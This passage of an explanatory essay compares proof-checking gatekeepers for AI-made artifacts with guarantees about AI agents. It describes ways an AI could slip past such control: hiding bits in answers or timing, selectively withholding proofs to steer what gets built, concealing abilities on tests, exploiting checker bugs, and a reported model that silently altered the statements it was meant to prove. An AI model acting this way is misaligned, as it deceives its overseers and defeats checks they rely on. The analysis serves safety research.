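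According to another commenter, a limit on information would require people to decide that some number of bits, *N*, is too few to manipulate anyone, and then use the AI at most *N* times. Nobody knows a safe value for *N*. It would probably depend on the time period, because 1,000 hostile bits in a minute seem more dangerous than 1,000 over a year. If several AIs could coordinate, they might have to share one allowance.

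Developers could also train the AI to prefer simple answers, which leave less room for hidden messages. But safety would then depend on what the training had done to the AI.

### Effects outside the artifact

A limit on the information in an answer is useless if the AI can affect the world in other ways. The same commenter points out that an AI might take longer or use more energy on some questions than on others. If an observer can distinguish 64 response times, the delay can convey 6 bits, six times what a uniqueness proof allows. Operators can close the timing channel by releasing every answer at a fixed time, but they have to identify each channel before they can close it.

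Research on the AI also opens a channel, because people who study its internal activity receive information from it. Monitoring an AI's reasoning therefore conflicts with limiting the information people receive from it. Monitoring can reveal that the AI is planning something, but it also exposes the people doing it to whatever the AI puts in its reasoning.

Moon and Varshney's theorem does not cover timing, hardware faults or operating system faults, and they recommend running the verified software inside a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. Ordinary sandboxes, however, are not themselves verified. They mention a recently disclosed Linux kernel fault that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade.

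A proof of confinement applies only if its model is a sound overapproximation of the deployed system. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* points out that no proof can settle whether it is, because that is a question about the physical world. The paper discusses the breach at the AI platform Hugging Face, which involved an AI's escape in July 2026, and notes that the escape happened in a real system, not in a model. Confinement therefore also has to work during training and testing, before any gatekeeper has an artifact to check.

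### Help with the specification

An AI that helps write the specification or the world model influences people through much more than a yes-or-no answer. Ammann does not want to fully automate world modelling, because that would expose people to the AI's mistakes and any hidden goals it had.

AI systems already change specifications without telling anyone. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a language model that made its task easier by silently changing the statements it was supposed to prove. Locking the statements, as the vericoding benchmark did, doesn't help if an AI wrote them.

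Moon and Varshney had AI write their specifications too. The AI that drafted the safety property could not see the code, so it could not simply redescribe what the code did. Three automated tests then checked that the specification was well formed, that a proof with its contents removed failed, and that a proof with a deliberate mistake failed.

For comparison, Moon and Varshney also let the AI see the code. In one case the template for the safety property did not suit the program, and the AI left one field of the model permanently empty. The property was about the contents of that field, so it was true but restricted nothing. The specification passed all three tests, and Dafny verified the result. They propose a further test for empty fields. This failure required no hostile intent, and a hostile AI could look for gaps that the next set of tests also misses.

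People may not be able to review every specification. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of real programming problems with machine-checked proofs, used AI to write the specifications and other AI systems to audit them. The examples inspected by hand were all correct, but checking every one that way was not feasible.

There is unlikely to be a program that can certify an AI's translation from ordinary language, either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. The result is about arbitrary texts, and a person who wrote an ambiguous requirement can often say what they meant, but their answer then becomes part of the trusted base.

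Using one AI for the specification and another for the artifact gives some protection, but less if both are copies of the same model, as in Dalrymple's 2024 workflow, because copies may share the same hidden goals. Dalrymple limits the abilities of the copies that help with the specification, but people still need to review it. Ammann accepts in the programme thesis of May 2026 that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore paying for tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

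### An AI that declines to help

Artifact checking stays safe if the AI refuses to work, but an AI that refuses selectively can still influence what people build. Suppose engineers ask for safety proofs for 20 competing designs and build whichever ones pass. An AI that could prove all 20 safe might submit proofs for only the designs it prefers. Every design the engineers built would meet the specification, but the AI would have chosen which ones got built. The engineers couldn't easily tell, because a missing proof looks the same whether the AI couldn't find it or chose not to submit it.

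If an AI refuses to produce proofs, people can give the same task to an unrelated AI. They can also train an AI directly on whether the checker accepts its proofs, which penalizes persistent refusal. The large verification projects of 2026 show that current models will do a great deal of this work, but neither those projects nor these remedies prove that a future model will.

Ammann's thesis assumes that AI agents can help with formal methods "without needing to be blindly trusted", but adds that the benefit still depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are. One of its open questions is whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

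### The capability ceiling

Ammann also sets an upper limit on the capabilities of the AI systems that guaranteed safe AI is meant for. These systems may be able to exploit human psychology, copy themselves to other computers or carry out research on their own, but they must not be able to discover new physical principles by computation alone and exploit them.

The limit exists because a world model can include only the physics its authors know. If an AI knew of an effect they didn't, it might design a controller that was safe in the model but harmful in reality. It might also use the effect to act on the world directly from the computer it runs on. Moon and Varshney's claim that capability makes no difference is compatible with this limit, because their theorem covers only the modelled actions.

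An AI could exploit familiar physics that the modellers left out, without having to discover new physics, which normally takes experiments. The simplified battery model, for example, tracks charge but ignores temperature. A controller that switched rapidly between charging and discharging could keep the charge in range while overheating the cells. For a given world model, the relevant ceiling may therefore be much lower than Ammann's, and it depends on how much the AI knows that the modellers overlooked.

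It would also be hard to tell when an AI had passed the ceiling. Tests can show that an AI has an ability, but an AI that fails a test may still have the ability, especially if it has a reason to hide it.

### A prover that knows only mathematics

In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro argues that people don't need powerful AI systems with goals of their own, because an AI that only accepts formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved just as well. A stricter version would train the prover only on mathematics, with no text about people, computers or current events. The prover would then have little idea what to say to a person, so a few spare bits in its answers would matter less. It would also know little about the systems around it.

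A prover that starts out ignorant of the world might not stay that way. A formal specification for a power grid contains information about power grids, and a prover that worked on thousands of such problems could learn a lot about the world. A prover that stayed ignorant also couldn't help people turn their wishes into specifications, so they would have to do that themselves or use another AI that knows about the world.

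A prover can also exploit a faulty checker without knowing anything about people. *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug* warns that training an AI against such a checker may reward it for finding the faults. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) examined three small models specialized in formal mathematics. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B appeared to solve 18 of 659 competition problems, but 8 of the 18 proofs depended on a fault in an old version of Lean's software. With a more elaborate search method, the same model produced 19 proofs that depended on the fault. The researchers caught these by having Lean list the axioms behind each proof, and found none from the other two models.

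Restricting the training data may also make a prover weaker. Claude, which wrote the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the consistency proof for con-leche, is a general-purpose model. Nobody has shown that a model trained only on mathematics could match it, especially on proofs about software. Knowing what a program is for helps a prover work out why it is correct.

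## How strong each guarantee must be and how much work it covers

The more often people rely on a guarantee, the stronger it has to be. An AI that answers questions or runs machinery may act billions of times, while a gatekeeper may release only a few thousand programs. The two designs' guarantees also differ in how long they last and what kinds of work they can cover.

### Kinds of guarantee and levels of verifier

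*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes three kinds of guarantee. A yes-or-no proof shows that a property holds in every case the world model allows. A sound bound shows that the probability of failure is no higher than a stated number. A proof of convergence shows only that an estimate approaches the right answer as the computer does more work.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and count levels 8 to 10 as strong:

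| Level | What the verifier provides | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | An informal assurance |
| 1–5 | Tests, from ad hoc trials to automated searches that also look at a system's internal states | Fuzz tests of a software library |
| 6–7 | An estimate that would become correct if the verifier ran forever | A network that learns to estimate the probability of harm |
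| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains unchecked after a finite time | BEAVER's running total of unresolved responses |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero | Claude's proofs about compiled libraries |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check | The interval from 10 to 90 MWh for the battery |

For a formal proof, they consider level 9 enough, because people only need to understand the checker. According to Ammann's post, an estimate at level 6 or 7 at least becomes steadily more trustworthy with more computation. Convergence alone doesn't ensure this, because an estimate can get worse for a long time before it gets better.

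The scale ranks only the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues have separate scales for world models and specifications, and a high level on one doesn't make up for a low level on another. For example, if developers trained a simulator as a black box (level 1 of 5 for world models), a level 9 proof about it applies only to the simulator. Either design can reach any level in principle.

### Failures per action and per artifact

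Suppose an AI acts directly on the world, and each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm. Over a billion actions, people should expect about 1,000 failures:

1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000

Now suppose the AI produces 10,000 artifacts instead, and each passes a check that leaves a one-in-a-million chance that the artifact is unsafe. The chance that any of them is unsafe is about 1%:

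1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

This comparison is fair only if "one in a million" is the risk of failure over an artifact's whole working life. If each of the 10,000 artifacts is a controller that acts 100,000 times, together they also take a billion actions, and a one-in-a-million risk per action would again mean 1,000 failures. The advantage comes from proving something about a fixed program once, for all its actions, so that the remaining risk is mostly an error in the trusted base. A yes-or-no guarantee about an agent would have the same advantage, but nobody has one for a large language model.

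To keep the chance of any failure below 1% over a billion separate actions, the risk per action would have to be about one in 100 billion. Testing can't establish that, because engineers would need about 300 billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident of a rate that low.

Even modest claims need a lot of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without anyone intervening probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of passing this test. They also note that the result may not hold if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars. They prefer theory to testing alone and give bridges as an example. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better understanding of engineering later cut the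 rate to under 0.4% per decade.

### An AI that looks for the weak point

A failure risk like one in a million usually refers to accidents. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the checker has a serious fault, and that accidental errors would trigger it in one artifact out of 10,000. The average risk per artifact is then one in a million. If the fault exists, accidents would get about one bad artifact past the checker in a batch of 10,000, while an AI that found the fault could get 10,000 bad artifacts through.

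The chance of any failure is at most about 1% in both cases, but the damage is very different. Under an optimizing AI, one discovery causes all the failures, so they are not independent. Engineers can limit this damage by releasing artifacts gradually or by reserving the most dangerous jobs for artifacts that have also passed an unrelated check.

Guarantees about an agent have a similar weakness if they concern its average behavior. A model that fails on one ordinary prompt in a million may fail every time for a user who has found a prompt that triggers the failure. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day.

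### Artifacts that are safe only separately

A collection of artifacts can be unsafe even if each one is safe by itself. Suppose one program can read a company's private files but has no network connection, and another can send data over the network but can't read private files. Neither can leak a secret alone, but together they can if the first program writes to a folder that the second one reads.

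*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general version of this. In its model, a system starts with some capabilities, and rules describe which combinations produce new ones. Applying the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new gives everything the system can do. If the only rule is that access to private files and access to the network together allow a leak, neither program can cause a leak alone, but the two combined can.

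Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The paper adds a way to audit them in AI agents. Spera also examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found that 42.6% included a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. Those steps were not necessarily dangerous, but they suggest that this kind of dependence is common.

Ten thousand artifacts form about 50 million pairs, but Spera's model makes it unnecessary to check each one. In the model, adding a capability never takes another away, so if the whole collection is safe together, every smaller group is safe too. A single fast calculation can check the whole collection, provided the list of rules is complete. Someone who doesn't know about a shared folder, for example, will leave out the rule that covers it.

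Physical limits can cause the same problem. Suppose two batteries share a power line that can carry 8 MWh per time step, and each controller may charge its battery by up to 5 MWh. Each is safe while the other is idle, but together they can draw 10 MWh. Engineers could give each controller a limit of 4 MWh and prove separately that it never exceeds this. In this approach, called assume-guarantee reasoning, the proof about one component may assume that the others keep to their limits. The engineers have to know what the components share before they can set those limits.

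Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, find that agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues more broadly that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and organizations in it, so safety claims about a component mean little without a context of use. That seems too strong for a property such as memory safety, but it is right about harms that depend on what other people and programs do.

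### How long a guarantee lasts

A proof relative to a world model becomes less reliable the longer people depend on it. Suppose a specification covers *n* steps, and the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will then meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^*n*

| Number of steps | Error chance of 0.001 per step | Error chance of 0.00001 per step |
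| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90.5% |

If the chance of error at each step, ε, is 0.001, the guaranteed chance of staying safe falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps, which a battery controller that acts once a minute reaches in less than 17 hours. The true chance of staying safe may be much higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But an AI that steers towards situations the model describes badly could raise ε.

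Dividing the time into shorter periods doesn't improve these numbers by itself. A hundred ten-step guarantees with the same ε per step still give a combined probability of 37%. Shorter periods help if engineers use each break to compare the model with what has happened and correct it, or if a backup controller can recover from an error.

A guarantee about an agent also expires when the agent's weights change, as they do when it keeps learning. Developers can stop the learning, repeat the proof after every update, or prove once that no permitted update can destroy the property. The last option would give a lasting guarantee by induction, and an AI would need the same kind of proof to rewrite itself safely. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes an early proposal of this kind, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, which rewrites its own code only after finding a suitable proof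 about the rewrite.

### Löb's theorem

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a logical obstacle to such proofs in a paper on "tiling agents", which build successors of the same kind as themselves. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarizes the paper, each agent has to prove that creating its successor will achieve a certain goal.

Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms and rules, that its action is safe. It wants to build a successor that works the same way. The agent can't predict each of the successor's actions, but it knows that the successor will have a proof for every one. To approve the successor, it needs the principle "if these axioms and rules prove that an action is safe, then the action is safe."

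Löb's theorem prevents the agent from proving this principle in general. Write □*X* for "the system can prove *X*". For any system that includes basic arithmetic, *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem as follows:

if the system proves □*X* → *X*, then it proves *X*

In other words, the system can prove "if I can prove *X*, then *X* is true" only for statements it can prove anyway. The theorem follows from three facts about provability:

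- If the system proves *A*, it also proves □*A*.
- The system proves that if □(*A* → *B*) and □*A*, then □*B*.
- The system proves □*A* → □□*A*.

It also needs a sentence *S* that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if the system can prove *S*, then *X*". Gödel showed how to construct such sentences in arithmetic. The argument then runs:

1. *S* implies □*S* → *X*. By the first two facts, □*S* therefore implies □□*S* → □*X*.
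2. By the third fact, □*S* implies □□*S*. So □*S* implies □*X*.
3. We assumed that the system proves □*X* → *X*. So □*S* implies *X*.
4. That is exactly what *S* states, so the system has proved *S*.
5. By the first fact, it also proves □*S*. Together with step 3, this proves *X*.

Now let *X* be "0 = 1". If the system could prove "if this system can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that it will never prove 0 = 1.

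The agent can still approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, if its own axioms are strong enough to prove the weaker ones sound. But that successor could only approve one with still weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

Researchers have found partial ways around this. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), there are infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of strength. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief face this obstacle, and presents two new logics that avoid it.

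Another approach is to give up certainty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probabilistic methods as a partial solution, and itself requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Errors then accumulate over generations. If each approval has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 50 approvals in a row are all correct is about 60%.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that the obstacle may not matter much, because recent AI has succeeded through statistical learning rather than logic. It also argues that an agent's proofs about its environment depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This objection is fair for proofs that need a world model, but weaker for questions such as whether new code can bypass a gatekeeper, which may need only a model of the computer.

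### When the artifact is another AI

Checking artifacts one at a time avoids Löb's obstacle. As *Paradoxes of rational agency* explains, accepting one of another agent's judgements is much easier than affirming in advance that all its judgements will be correct. An agent that receives a proof with each proposed action can check the proof for itself. The paper mentions forbidding the other agent to act and using it only as a theorem-proving assistant, which is close to the role of an untrusted AI behind a gatekeeper.

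A successor AI is also an artifact, but letting it act freely requires a proof about everything it will do. The checker would then need an agent guarantee, which means reasoning about a large network and is difficult for that reason. If the successor can write and run programs, it also belongs to a class of agents for which no algorithm can always determine whether an agent is dangerous. Franco and Gershenson imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Determining whether this agent is dangerous requires determining whether the harmless program finishes, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

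If the agent's memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can always find the answer, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that self-modification only shifts the difficulty from determining whether a system is safe to determining whether its changes preserve safety.

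These results rule out a procedure that gives the right answer for every possible agent, but they leave open a proof about one agent that developers designed for the purpose. They also leave open a sound checker that, like a compiler's validator, rejects whatever it can't verify, though such a checker might reject every successor worth having.

Developers can avoid the problem by putting the successor behind the same gatekeeper as its predecessor. Nobody then has to approve the successor's judgement, and no system has to prove its own soundness, because people vouch for the checker from outside. Developers still have to ensure that neither AI can alter or bypass the gatekeeper, and they should recheck the world model for gaps that a more capable AI could exploit.

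### Work that nobody can specify

The best argument for agent guarantees is that people use AI for a lot of conversation, advice and open-ended work that has no formal specification. A gatekeeper can't check whether career advice is good unless someone has defined good advice.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider some ways to specify harmless advice. One is to require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to find out what the AI believes. Another is to measure something that normally goes along with harm, such as complaints, but an AI that minimizes complaints might learn to do so by flattering people. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

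"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 1, people judge the system by their intuitions. At level 2, a black-box AI interprets a rule written in ordinary language. Handwritten formal rules for limited properties start at level 3, and a level 7 specification would encode everything people might want in every situation. Specifications for conversation are mostly at levels 1 and 2, where a checker can't prove anything.

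An agent guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice needs a definition of harm just as much as a proof about a single answer does. Agent guarantees cover more only if they concern something other than the outputs, such as the AI's objective. In an assistance game, the unknown θ stands for whatever the person wants, so nobody has to write those preferences down. If the off-switch theorem applied to a real AI, it could cover advice as easily as battery control, but its assumptions about the human, the prior and the machine's objective currently prevent that.

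Hatfield-Dodds challenges the artifact design on the same ground. People should use verified software where it performs best, but it will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so some valuable work will remain outside the guarantee and someone has to deal with its risks. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that developers can restrict AI to producing tools. A user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what a robot should do next and sending the answer to the robot. Omohundro replies, in a comment on Ammann's post, that this is a reason to use formal methods to protect the infrastructure that such agents could attack.

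Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, but argues that many narrow applications can add up to wide coverage. Each application would have its own specification and world model, but the method of producing them would be general. A domain can qualify even if it involves people, as long as their behaviour averages out. For example, a grid operator can predict the total demand of a million households fairly well if they don't all act at once, even though it can't predict when one of them will boil a kettle. Specifications and world models are also reusable when a better AI arrives, whereas testers have to repeat their evaluation for each new AI.

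Dalrymple and colleagues give another reason for optimism about such domains. Describing an environment may often be easier than understanding the AI that acts in it. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy for playing it well. This favours the artifact design wherever people can write down the rules, but they can't do this for conversation.

Neither side estimates how much valuable work the artifact design could cover. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent systems can turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. If he is right, coverage would grow over time. But adding narrow applications increases coverage only within the domains that people can specify.

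### Filters that require no proof

Without a formal specification, developers often rely on filters that read a model's prompts or answers and block those that look harmful. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on such filters under cryptographic assumptions.

For some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof relies on puzzles that take a known amount of time to solve. A harmful request can be hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. Filtering answers is similarly limited, because for any model there could be another whose answers have harmful consequences but can't be told apart from the first model's by any efficient filter, even one with more computing power than the model.

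Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in these proofs are contrived, but still conclude that developers can't make an AI safe purely from the outside. They apply this to Bengio's proposal to use a Scientist AI as a guardrail. Even a more powerful predictor might miss some dangerous outputs. They also ask why anyone would still use the untrusted AI if the guardrail has to be just as intelligent. One possible answer is that the untrusted AI can act while the predictor only estimates probabilities, though Bengio now argues that developers could build an agent from the predictor too.

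Ball and colleagues study filters that don't require the model to supply a proof. Such a filter sees only the prompt and the answer, and has to work out for itself whether the answer is harmful. A gatekeeper that requires proofs can reject everything that arrives without a proof, including harmless answers. To get a hidden danger past a sound checker, an AI would have to prove that the danger wasn't there.

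Proof-checking works only if the specification covers the danger. Ball and colleagues assume that neither the model nor the filter can directly consult whatever determines how harmful an answer is, which is realistic for advice. Their result is therefore a reason to distrust filters in conversation and open-ended work, where proof-checking can't replace them, but it is little reason to distrust a proof about a battery controller.

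### How much to demand

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI disagree about how strong guarantees must be. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro called proof the only path to controllable AGI (AI with general abilities at or above human level). They compare their plan for hardware that won't run unproved programs to drug regulation, which keeps a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it meets safety standards. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark wants harm to be physically impossible.

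*provably safe ai worldview and projects*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes a more limited case for proof, based on the expectation that massive AI-driven attacks will be too fast for people to handle. AI-powered defences will therefore need rules, and attackers will probably exploit any rules that nobody has proved robust. The proof only has to cover stated classes of attack, which are far easier to specify than the absence of all harm.

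The 2024 paper that Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote with Dalrymple and colleagues is more cautious. It says that guaranteed safe AI may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees, although the alternative it describes also involves proofs about policies that people have extracted from a network. It recommends a portfolio that includes less demanding methods, such as testing, because nobody knows how soon more dangerous AI will arrive. Ammann also presents guaranteed safe AI as one critical part of such a portfolio, suited to some risks and not to others.

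Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, regards formal verification as one imperfect layer among several. A comment on Ammann's post compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but let harm through only where the holes line up. The commenter thinks "guaranteed safe" is a misnomer on this view. Ammann doesn't see the approach that way, but another commenter suggests that the two may agree about the portfolio as a whole. The metaphor fits the evidence well, with the caveat that an AI can search for the place where the holes line up. Proof helps by confining the holes to the trusted base.

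The disagreement matters most for an AI that nobody can prove safe. Tegmark and Omohundro say that anyone who wants to be sure an AI never lies should run only versions proven not to lie. Nobody can yet state that property formally for a chatbot, so a strict rule would prohibit today's chatbots rather than make them safe. Under the portfolio view, people would keep using them with tests and monitoring, and accept a risk that nobody can bound.
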